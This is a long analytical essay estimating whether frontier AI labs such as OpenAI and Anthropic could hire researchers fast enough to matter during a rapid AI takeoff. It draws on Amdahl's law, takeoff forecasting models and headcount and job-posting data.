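# How fast frontier AI labs could expand their research workforce during rapid AI acceleration

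## Why human researchers could become the scarce input

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. For most of their history, their progress depended on data, computing power and the work of their researchers. In 2026, AI agents became another large input. These are language models set up to carry out a task over many steps, writing and running code as they go. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, agents at OpenAI now work 5.7 eight-hour days for each day that a researcher works.

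If AI agents take over most but not all of AI research, the work left to people may limit overall progress, however fast the agents run. Human researchers would then be the binding input, meaning the one whose shortage sets the pace, and adding more of the other inputs would help little. Labs could try to hire more people, but hiring researchers and getting them working takes time, and a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human researchers, would last only months to about two years.

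### What people still do in late 2026

A researcher might suspect that more mathematical proofs in the training data would make a model better at programming. She has to choose that question over a dozen others and design an experiment that could answer it. Then someone has to write the code, train a few small models, and judge whether the difference between them is real. Finally, someone has to decide whether to drop the idea, repeat the experiment at a larger scale, or build the idea into the next flagship model.

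OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a similar breakdown, devised by the research institute Epoch AI. Agent use grew across the stages between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, as updated in November 2026, estimates how often agents finish a task on their own. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

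Those averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run and 35% of the time at launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 43% for building research infrastructure and 58% for analysis. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to fix.

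OpenAI's figures for code seem inconsistent with Anthropic's. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merges, which suggests that people now write little code themselves. The labs differ, but their figures also measure different things. An agent can write almost every line of a program while a person steps in twice to redirect it, and OpenAI would presumably not count that as a task the agent finished alone.

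People have more control over the two ends of the research process, coming up with the core ideas and approving major steps. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's specialists say people came up with most of the core ideas behind the models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas. In pre-training, the first and largest phase of building a model, some staff had worked out solutions jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Pistillo and colleagues point out that senior staff at the labs also still approve costly or hard-to-reverse steps, such as a large training run or a release.

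It is unclear how long this will last. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in a research session with the choices people had made. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. The result shows models improving at a kind of judgement that people regard as their own, but it does not show that they can set a research agenda, because choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing which project should get a month of computing. By August, on Anthropic's own rating, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved. Claude did not operate with full autonomy in any part of that work that Anthropic measured.

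### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors gives limited returns, because some part of every program has to run in sequence. The same arithmetic applies to any process in which only some parts speed up.

Let a project take one year of a team's time. The automated share, f, is the fraction of that work which AI can do without people, and human-only tasks make up the remaining 1 − f. If AI does its share s times as fast as people did, the project now takes (1 − f) + f/s years. The speed-up is one divided by that:

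speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

With f = 0.9 and agents ten times as fast as people, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 years, a speed-up of about 5.3. Agents a thousand times as fast bring it to 9.9. No agent, however fast, brings it past 10, because the human tenth of the work still takes a tenth of a year. When the automated tasks are nearly instant and headcount stays fixed, the ceiling is

speed-up ≤ 1 / (1 − f)

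which is 2 at f = 0.5, 10 at f = 0.9 and 100 at f = 0.99.

Counting people gives the same expression. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, assumes that all L of a lab's people work only on human-only tasks. Labour on each of those tasks is then L/(1 − f). A lab with 500 researchers at f = 0.9 has as many people on each remaining task as a lab of 5,000 would have had before automation.

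A lab has a good reason to hire in the middle of an automation boom, because when 90% of tasks are automated (f = 0.9), one new researcher adds as much labour per task as ten did at f = 0. Still, 20% more staff means 20% more labour per task at any level of automation. A lab can also increase labour per task by automating more. Halving the human-only share of tasks, for example by going from f = 0.90 to f = 0.95, has the same effect as doubling the staff (L), since L divided by half of (1 − f) equals 2L/(1 − f). A 20% increase in staff has the same effect as raising f from 0.90 to just under 0.917.

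OpenAI's success rates allow a crude guess at how fast automation frees up human labour. On tasks of two to four hours, the share that agents could not finish alone fell from 77% to 54% in seven months. If all human-only work had shrunk at the same rate, the labour available for each remaining task would have grown by 43% without any hiring. The measure is surely not representative of all such work, because it leaves out longer projects, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. Still, the 43% gives some idea of how much recruiting would have to add in seven months to match automation.

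The identity L/(1 − f) also overstates the gains from both hiring and automation. It assumes that everyone freed from coding by agents can do the remaining work. In *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 Transformer article, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought suggested that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations might number only in the "double digits". If he is right, the L that matters for choosing research questions is a few dozen people, and hiring several hundred capable engineers would hardly change it. The identity also ignores the parallelization penalty, which means that many people working at once achieve less than the same total hours worked in sequence.

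Human tasks may not form a strict bottleneck. A reader replying to a post by Kwa on the forum LessWrong pointed out that if engineers spend half their time on tasks other than coding, and can't skip them, faster coding can at most double the amount of code they write. Yet code commits per engineer at Anthropic are about five times what they were six months earlier, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. By the same reasoning, a fivefold rise would mean that coding used to fill at least four-fifths of the working day. More likely, much of the new code is worth less than the old, or engineers now write code in place of some other work. The limit, known as Amdahl's law, holds only for a fixed mix of tasks, and people change the mix when one task becomes faster.

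### Whether people are already the limit

Anthropic's experience suggests that human attention has become scarce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June 2026 Claude was producing code faster than people could review it, and that the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. In October, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce. It found that agents spent around 80% of session time waiting for human input, and that the share of interactive sessions spent setting up and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because leaving a session idle has little downside and an engineer with a dozen open will naturally leave most of them waiting.

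The evidence on the other side is stronger. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated doubling is uncertain, since the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree may have helped start the speed-up but, on METR's account, cannot explain why it has lasted.

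Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work depend a good deal on how they are asked. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls and interviews in which Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. By Amdahl's law, that requires f to be at least 0.92. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff a more concrete question, which was what they would give up for three months to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 people without them, then 60/(1 − f) = 100 and f is 0.4. This is far below 0.92 but within the range of 0.25 to 0.5 that METR's February note assumed for the start of the year.

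Part of the gap may exist because OpenAI's staff assumed they could still use other agents if they gave up frontier ones. But people probably think harder when asked for a price than when asked for a multiple, and a value of 0.4 would leave humans doing a great deal of the research.

In a separate question, the same staff would have given up 30% of their team's computing capacity. They apparently regard losing 30% of compute as about as painful as losing 40% of their colleagues, which suggests compute is slightly scarcer. OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A lab that hired enough researchers to overcome a staff shortage could then run short of compute, with more people waiting to test their ideas on the same capacity.

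### From a decision to hire to useful work

Four delays separate a lab's decision to expand from any extra research.

*Finding people* takes longer as automation advances, because fewer candidates can do the work that remains. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and NDTV reports that Anthropic's hiring managers now stress autonomy and judgement over specific technical expertise. A lab hiring in an emergency would have to recruit from this smaller group, probably at the same time as all its rivals.

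*Getting people released and admitted* covers the time between a signed offer and the first day at work. Candidates may have to give notice to their current employer or be bound by a noncompete agreement. Those from abroad may need a visa, and the lab has to vet anyone who will handle its models. Higher pay shortens only some of these waits.

*Ramp-up* is the period between a new hire's first day and full productivity. New hires have to learn the lab's code, its tools and many unpublished results about what has already failed. Agents may shorten this period. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, traffic has declined on an internal OpenAI channel where researchers ask colleagues for help with technical faults, and one team has ended its staffed support sessions. An agent that can explain the codebase at any hour should help new hires as much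 as existing staff. It is more doubtful that an agent can pass on a sense of which ideas are worth trying.

*Fitting people into teams* also takes up existing staff's time. They have to interview newcomers, explain the work, divide it up again and keep more people informed. Anthropic's employees spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and Inc. Russia reports that part of the increase came from staff growth. The rise was 16% among technical staff without managerial duties. Some of that must reflect the new work of directing agents, so 16% is an upper limit on the increase caused by growth alone.

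Because hiring and training take time, a lab's total headcount, research workforce and usable research labour can change at very different rates, though news reports tend to conflate them. Total headcount includes sales, legal and support staff. The research workforce includes only the people who do or direct AI research and research engineering. Usable research labour is the productive time this workforce supplies over a given period, after subtracting the time lost while new hires get up to speed and the hours their colleagues spend recruiting and training them.

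A hypothetical hire shows how headcount can grow sooner than research output. She accepts an offer two months after the lab decides to expand, starts work at month five, and steadily reaches full productivity over the next six months. At month three she has contributed nothing. At month six she counts fully in the headcount but has done only about a twelfth of a month's work at full productivity. By month twelve she has done four months' work, minus any time her colleagues spent helping her.

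During a fast takeoff, hiring can ease the limit that human labour places on research only if it adds enough usable research labour within three, six and twelve months of the decision to hire. That addition must be large compared with the labour the lab already has, and with the gain that would come over the same months as the share of work only humans can do shrinks.

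## What takeoff forecasts assume about human headcount

Forecasters have built several mathematical models of how AI could speed up its own development. Most of them fix the number of human researchers in advance, either as a constant or on a schedule, so a shortage of researchers never causes a lab to hire more. Epoch AI's GATE model is an exception because it links research labour to spending. But each model has a formula for how research output depends on labour, which can be used to estimate roughly what an unplanned hiring drive would add.

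### Doubling the staff in Kwa's model

In his February 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa multiplies two quantities to get research output. One is the number of people per remaining human task, L/(1 − f), raised to a power α. The other is computing capacity, C, raised to a power ζ:

research output = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

The labour exponent, α, determines how much an increase in staff raises output. Kwa does not estimate it directly. He assumes that α + ζ lies between 0.8 and 1, and that α makes up between 12% and 35% of that sum. The lowest possible value of α is therefore 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096, and the highest is 0.35 × 1 = 0.35. If a lab doubles its staff while compute and automation stay the same, its output grows by a factor of 2^α:

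2^0.096 ≈ 1.07, a gain of 7%

2^0.35 ≈ 1.27, a gain of 27%

To double its output through hiring alone, a lab would need about seven times its current staff at the top of this range and more than a thousand times at the bottom. Compute has a much larger effect. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and his ranges put ζ between 0.52 and 0.88, so one year of compute growth raises output by 64% to 132%.

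Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses". He took them from other forecasting models and from asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the whole project. The OpenAI staff survey, where the answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of compute, offers a rough check. If losing either would do equal harm, a formula of Kwa's type gives labour about 41% of the combined exponent, which is somewhat above his range. Doubling the staff would then raise output by 26% to 33%. These figures may be too high, because researchers may overvalue the contribution of researchers.

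Kwa's schedule already has staff numbers doubling every year until 2029, an eightfold rise from the start of 2026, and then growing by 10% a year. An emergency hiring drive would therefore matter only to the extent that it exceeded this planned growth. In the median run, AI passes 99% automation of AI research in late 2032, when headcount is growing by only 10% a year and that growth adds 1% to 3% to annual output. By then automation has contributed far more than hiring could, because the number of people available for each remaining task rises fiftyfold as f, the automated share of research, goes from 0.5 to 0.99. Kwa found that changing labour's share of the exponent hardly moved his forecast date, because compute and labour per task both grow so quickly.

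### People in the AI Futures Model

Kwa wrote his model as a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters to his eight. In the larger model, people contribute by writing code and by using what the modellers call research taste to decide which experiments are worth running and what to learn from them.

For coding, the modellers combine human and AI labour and then apply a parallelization penalty with an exponent of about 0.5, so doubling coding labour counts as only about 41% more. The number of experiments rises by less than that, because experiments also need compute.

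The modellers average research taste across the lab's researchers. In their original settings, someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. Hiring another median researcher doesn't raise the average and may lower it, while one outstanding recruit among a thousand people barely changes it. The average probably understates what the best people contribute, since a few of them set the direction for everyone else. Even so, it captures a real difference between the two kinds of work, since adding ordinary engineers gets more code written but doesn't improve the lab's choice of experiments.

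As in Kwa's model, nothing that happens during a run can change how fast the workforce grows. When the modellers revised their forecast in December 2025, they projected slower growth in both staff and compute at the leading lab, which together delayed the predicted automation of coding by about a year. The AI Futures Project, which maintains the model, has not updated those projections since, and Brendan Halstead, one of its modellers, calls them somewhat rough.

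In the AI Futures Model, labs also eventually stop needing human researchers. The model's first milestone is an automated coder, which can do all of a lab's coding. A later one is a superhuman AI researcher, after which another human hire adds nothing. In Kwa's model, f approaches 1 but never reaches it, so some human work always remains and each person covers a growing share of research. Someone has little reason to start a long recruiting campaign if they expect full automation within a year or two, but very good reason if they expect humans to keep doing the last 1% of tasks for a decade.

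### How much larger teams lose

An exponent of 0.5 is only one guess at the parallelization penalty. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland estimate others by comparing three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier lab, with 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total compute, but 800 employees and one week to work, and none of its researchers or engineers is better than today's median. AutomatedCorp has the equivalent of 200,000 world-class employees and 50 years to work.

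Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if removing that much labour would severely slow a lab, adding a similar amount should speed it up about as much. They put AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp at ten times or more, with a best guess of 20.

To allow for the parallelization penalty, they made the step up in headcount fiftyfold and the step down only fivefold. This is roughly the same as assuming an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000:

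5^0.7 ≈ 3.1

50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Doubling the workforce gives 62% more effective labour with an exponent of 0.7 and 23% more with an exponent of 0.3. The lower exponent is an average over a very wide range, so it does not necessarily apply to a lab growing from 4,000 to 5,000. The penalty probably increases gradually, which would make it smaller for the first thousand recruits than for the last thousand. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these exponents to make their comparison cautious and did not fit them to data. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that parallel research has an upper limit.

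The comparison between NormalCorp and SlowCorp is better evidence that automation would speed up research than that hiring would. NormalCorp outperforms SlowCorp because it has more researchers, better researchers and more working time, while a recruiting drive mostly adds more researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland say that AI companies effectively can't pay more to get faster or much better employees.

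### Whether people or compute limit research

New researchers need compute to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, so extra people without extra compute add nothing once compute is fully in use.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, this suggests that compute can do some of the work of people. The estimate was 2.58, based on 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. That would make compute and researchers strong substitutes,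 so a lab short of compute could hire more people to choose its experiments more carefully.

They then assumed that researchers need a certain number of experiments close in size to the latest models, not just a certain amount of compute. As models have grown, the price of those experiments has risen faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make researchers and large experiments strict complements.

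The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu took their headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. They also assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because that estimate is meant to show how labs trade off large experiments against people, and the assumption holds the number of large experiments constant throughout the data.

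For hiring, the exact value of σ matters little unless it is close to zero. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight, and ignore the parallelization penalty. If a lab doubles its staff with the same compute, its output rises by 47% with σ at 2.58 and by 41% with σ at 1, the value built into Kwa's formula. The AI Futures Model's median of about 0.87 gives 40%. The results diverge widely only when labour grows much more. A hundredfold increase, which AI agents might supply, raises output about 35-fold with σ at 2.58, tenfold at 1 and sevenfold at 0.87. The disagreement over substitution therefore matters mostly for forecasts about agents. A lab planning to hire mainly needs to know whether σ is close to zero, because new staff could then do little without more compute.

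Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that compute is already the limit. Its rough guess is that labs use about 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. If the compute for AI researchers came out of the share for experiments, running them would make sense only when their ideas were better than those of the best human researchers. On this argument, human recruits have one advantage over AI ones, because they use none of the lab's compute to think, though they would still want a share of the 10% for their experiments.

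Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that compute is such a tight limit. They consider the objection that a lab already balancing its spending between staff and chips might be like a farm, where a hundred times less water would greatly reduce the wheat harvest but a hundred times more would hardly increase it. They answer that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, so there can't be anything very special about the current balance. This history shows that researchers can work with very different amounts of compute, but it is weaker evidence about adding people to a fixed amount of compute, because labs were expanding both at the same time.

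If small experiments predict the behaviour of large models well enough, a lab can keep many more people busy with the chips it has. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence for this mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at ever larger scales. On balance, Kwa's exponents and the answers of OpenAI's staff both suggest that compute is somewhat scarcer than people at present, but neither suggests that extra researchers would be useless.

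### Holding the number of researchers fixed

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves hiring out altogether. Tadepalli wants to know whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in either compute or human researchers, so headcount has to stay constant by definition. Research in this model consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do. However much AI labour a lab has, its research capacity cannot exceed

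L × (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ now measures how far one research task can make up for another. If tasks can't replace each other at all, σ is 0 and the expression becomes L/(1 − f), the limit from Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's baseline is 0.61, which allows a lab to compensate for slow human tasks by doing more of the automated ones. At f = 0.9, this raises the ceiling from 10 times L to about 366 times L.

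Hiring 20% more researchers always raises the ceiling by 20%, but it may raise output by much less. A lab with 1,000 researchers, f at 0.9, and agents that do the work of another 9,000 is far below its ceiling. Its capacity is the total of 10,000, so another 200 researchers would add 2%. If the agents did the work of many millions, human tasks would limit output, and the same 200 people would add nearly 20%.

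Automation also raises the ceiling, and Tadepalli estimates how quickly using METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. On the baseline figures, better software alone halves the share of research that only humans can do about every seven months. This doubles the labour per remaining task, compared with the 43% rise implied by OpenAI's success rates. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling rises about 20-fold a year. Staff numbers at frontier labs have grown far more slowly, by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4 a year.

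These estimates are very uncertain. In the baseline, automation raises the ceiling at 3.45 times the rate of past staff growth, measured in logarithms, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. At the bottom of that interval, hiring at the historical pace would raise the ceiling faster than automation would.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different input values. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. The only obstacle was slow growth in the efficiency of AI labour in 37%, and slow automation of human tasks in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. Still, the results suggest that a fixed number of researchers is less likely to stop an acceleration than a shortage of AI labour, at least in a model that leaves out shortages of experimental compute.

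### An AI workforce of millions

Other estimates make a shortage of AI labour seem unlikely. Chan and colleagues, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that one developer's computing capacity could support an AI workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers. They start from the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, that OpenAI could generate in a day, which is around 10^13. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the calculation treats as one researcher's working day. The rest is division:

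10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

The result is 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The calculation estimates how much AI labour a lab could run, but not which tasks that labour could do. If a senior researcher has to approve a training run, for example, having 20 million agents instead of 20 does not make the approval faster. The calculation also assumes that AI has already reached expert level and costs about as much to run as it does today. It counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that now serves customers.

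Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks as one of four frictions that could slow an intelligence explosion. The others are diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, and processes that take time, such as training runs. They think automation could advance quickly enough to overcome the human bottleneck, but they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much those tasks will slow progress.

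If some tasks do stay human-only, a huge AI workforce makes researchers more valuable, even though the number of agents could make hiring seem pointless. For a lab with 2,000 researchers, 20 million AI workers and f at 0.9, Tadepalli's formula implies that 20% more researchers would increase research capacity by about 18%, compared with 2% in the example with 9,000 researchers' worth of AI labour. This combination is somewhat artificial, because AI good enough to justify the figure of 20 million would probably leave people with less than a tenth of the work.

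### How much time a lab would have

The value of an extra researcher also depends on whether she arrives in time to contribute. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence within a year. Its successor, the AI Futures Model, produces a wide range of outcomes, and Eli Lifland adjusts its results for factors it omits, such as AI's effect on chip production.

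Chan and colleagues instead calculate how long progress would take to become ten times as fast after AI had fully automated AI research. The answer depends on how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, for which they use about 1.4. Each doubling of quality then takes 76% as long as the one before, starting from 4.5 months. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 study for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, has a lower central estimate of 1.2, according to Tadepalli, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If Chan and colleagues had used 1.2, each doubling would take about 87% as long as the last. With a value below 1, progress would slow down.

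| Forecast | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 9 months |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025, with Lifland's settings | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Under 1 year in 26% of runs, under 3 years in 43% |
| Lifland's adjusted forecast, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 years |
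| Chan and colleagues | Full automation of AI research | Ten times the present pace | About 17 months |
| The same calculation with the estimate from Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI research | Ten times the present pace | About 31 months |

The periods of 17 and 31 months are of limited use for planning recruitment because they begin when AI can already do all of the research. New staff have to become productive earlier, while AI does most of the coding but people still choose the experiments. In *AI 2027*, only about half a year separates the superhuman coder from an AI that matches the best human researchers. If the lab waited until it had the superhuman coder to decide to expand, a recruit who started work five months later would have about a month before AI could do her job.

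A lab would have more time if it began hiring before it had an automated coder. In its latest update, the AI Futures Project estimates that AI progress is at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The update also makes a simple extrapolation from Kokotajlo's estimates. He thinks that AI currently makes coding at the labs twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Halstead is more cautious and gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030.

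The AI Futures Project has also somewhat slowed the takeoff in its forecasts, because a lab has to train a new model before most software improvements take effect. Halstead sets a six-month minimum for the takeoff in a quarter of his simulations to allow for unforeseen delays. All the group's current forecasts assume that labs go as fast as technically feasible, so a pause imposed by a government or by the labs would give new researchers more time to become useful.

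## How fast OpenAI and Anthropic have grown

Kwa's forecast assumes that lab staff double every year until 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown faster than that without any emergency, so a crash hiring programme would have to exceed an already high rate. But most of this growth is in total headcount, and much of it has come from hiring people to sell products.

### Headcount since the start of 2023

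Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The figures come from the registration statement, or S-1, that Anthropic filed with US regulators in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its workforce grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, doubling about every 8.4 months. Anthropic also reported growth of about 170% over the previous year, which implies roughly 1,960 employees in September 2025.

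The figures for earlier years come from the press. The Information, a technology news site, reported headcounts for both companies during 2023. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026).

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Later in 2023 | 300 | 770 |
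| End of 2024 | About 940 | – |
| September 2025 | About 1,960 (implied) | – |
| March 2026 | – | About 4,500 |
| September 2026 | About 5,300 | – |
| End of 2026 | – | About 8,000 (planned) |

The early figures for Anthropic conflict. Contrary Research reports 1,097 employees in 2025, a 471% increase since 2022, which implies about 190 people in 2022. The Information reports 85 at the start of 2023. The Information's figure seems more reliable because it has a specific date, but growth rates from such a small base don't mean much.

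Anthropic's headcount growth slowed slightly, from about 3.1-fold in 2024 to 2.7-fold in the year to September 2026, but the number of people it added each month, net of departures, rose from about 50 to nearly 280. It hired faster partly because it built up its recruiting capacity. Its recruiting staff grew faster than its technical staff, and hires per recruiter rose 1.4-fold between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026).

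Anthropic has also deliberately slowed its growth. In November 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the team had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year and that the company had then slowed hiring to maintain quality. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said, according to Contrary Research. The S-1 reports 940 employees at the end of that year, which is consistent with headcount having nearly stopped growing. Headcount then doubled in the next nine months.

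OpenAI's workforce grew twelvefold between February 2023 and March 2026, doubling about every 10 months. It planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 people in the last nine months of 2026, which would mean doubling every 11 months, slightly slower than its past average. OpenAI was also buying companies at the time, and their employees would presumably count towards the total.

The 8,000 figure is a target, and OpenAI has since had some reason to fall short of it. Its annualized revenue at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). With flat sales, OpenAI may want fewer new salespeople, but it could still afford to keep hiring researchers, as it ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

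At Anthropic's recent growth rate, a lab's headcount rises by 28% in three months and 64% in six. At OpenAI's rate, it rises by 22% and 50% over the same periods. These increases are large even on the timescale of a fast takeoff, but they only measure the number of people on the payroll. At least 63% of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined within the past year. A lab that tried to hire even faster would have to rely on people who had only just learned the work to train new hires.

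### How much of the growth was in research

Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's workforce over a year, according to a report on the company's employment that Financial Express describes. Applying those shares to the S-1 headcounts gives an estimated rise in technical staff from about 1,200 to about 3,000. This 2.5-fold growth is slightly slower than that of the company as a whole. The dates of the shares and the headcounts may not match exactly. Because "technical" includes engineers who build and maintain products, 3,000 is an upper limit on Anthropic's research workforce.

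Job advertisements suggest a much smaller number. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the roles that the labs were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both labs, and its share had risen in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of that increase was in technical jobs helping customers use AI, which could easily be mistaken for research in a headcount table.

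These percentages give rough estimates of research hiring. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with its chip project, which Denain and Hutcheson give as 3% of its listings, so it had about 700 listings in all. About 50 of those were for research. If the 3,500 people OpenAI planned to add were divided in the same way, about 245 would be researchers. The same method gives Anthropic about 400 new researchers in the year to September 2026, out of a net increase of 3,340 employees.

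These estimates could be badly wrong. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. A listing also doesn't show how many people a team already has, so a team with 20 openings might be large or might not exist yet. Postings probably understate research in particular, because a lab can approach a well-known researcher without advertising a job, and because some of the engineers who build training environments are doing research engineering under a different job title. The increase of roughly 1,800 in Anthropic's technical staff is an upper limit on the number of researchers it added in a year, which could plausibly be anywhere from 400 to well over 1,000.

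Comparing labs by total headcount is no better. Epoch AI, which collects staff counts from company statements and press reports, cautions that companies don't all count in the same way. For Google, it uses the staff of the main AI division, Google DeepMind, which may leave out support jobs that OpenAI's total includes. Labs also differ in what work they outsource. Elon Musk's xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data, such as labelling examples for training, while the other labs mostly outsource this work.

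Even a published count of researchers would need careful reading, because a lab may use the word broadly. In its account of how agents have changed its work, OpenAI uses "researchers" to mean everyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. That is close to the research workforce as defined here, but far broader than the few dozen people who may produce the main ideas.

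### Replacing people who leave

A growing company has to hire more people than it adds, to replace those who leave. The venture firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them, according to Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. The ratio was 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. At these ratios, a net gain of 100 engineers takes about 160 hires at Anthropic, 185 at OpenAI and almost 700 at Google.

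The labs do much better on SignalFire's other measure. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* (2025) reports that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI. If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic loses about 11% a year and OpenAI about 18%.

The ratio of 2.68 hires per departure and the 11% annual loss rate can't both describe Anthropic's recent growth. Over the year to September 2026, the company averaged roughly 3,400 employees and gained 3,340. If it had made 2.68 hires for every departure, almost 2,000 people would have left, or nearly 60% of the average workforce. If it had lost 11%, about 375 people would have left and it would have made some 3,700 hires, about ten for each departure. The 11% rate is far more believable. The 2.68 ratio covers only engineers and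 comes from an earlier period, when Anthropic was smaller.

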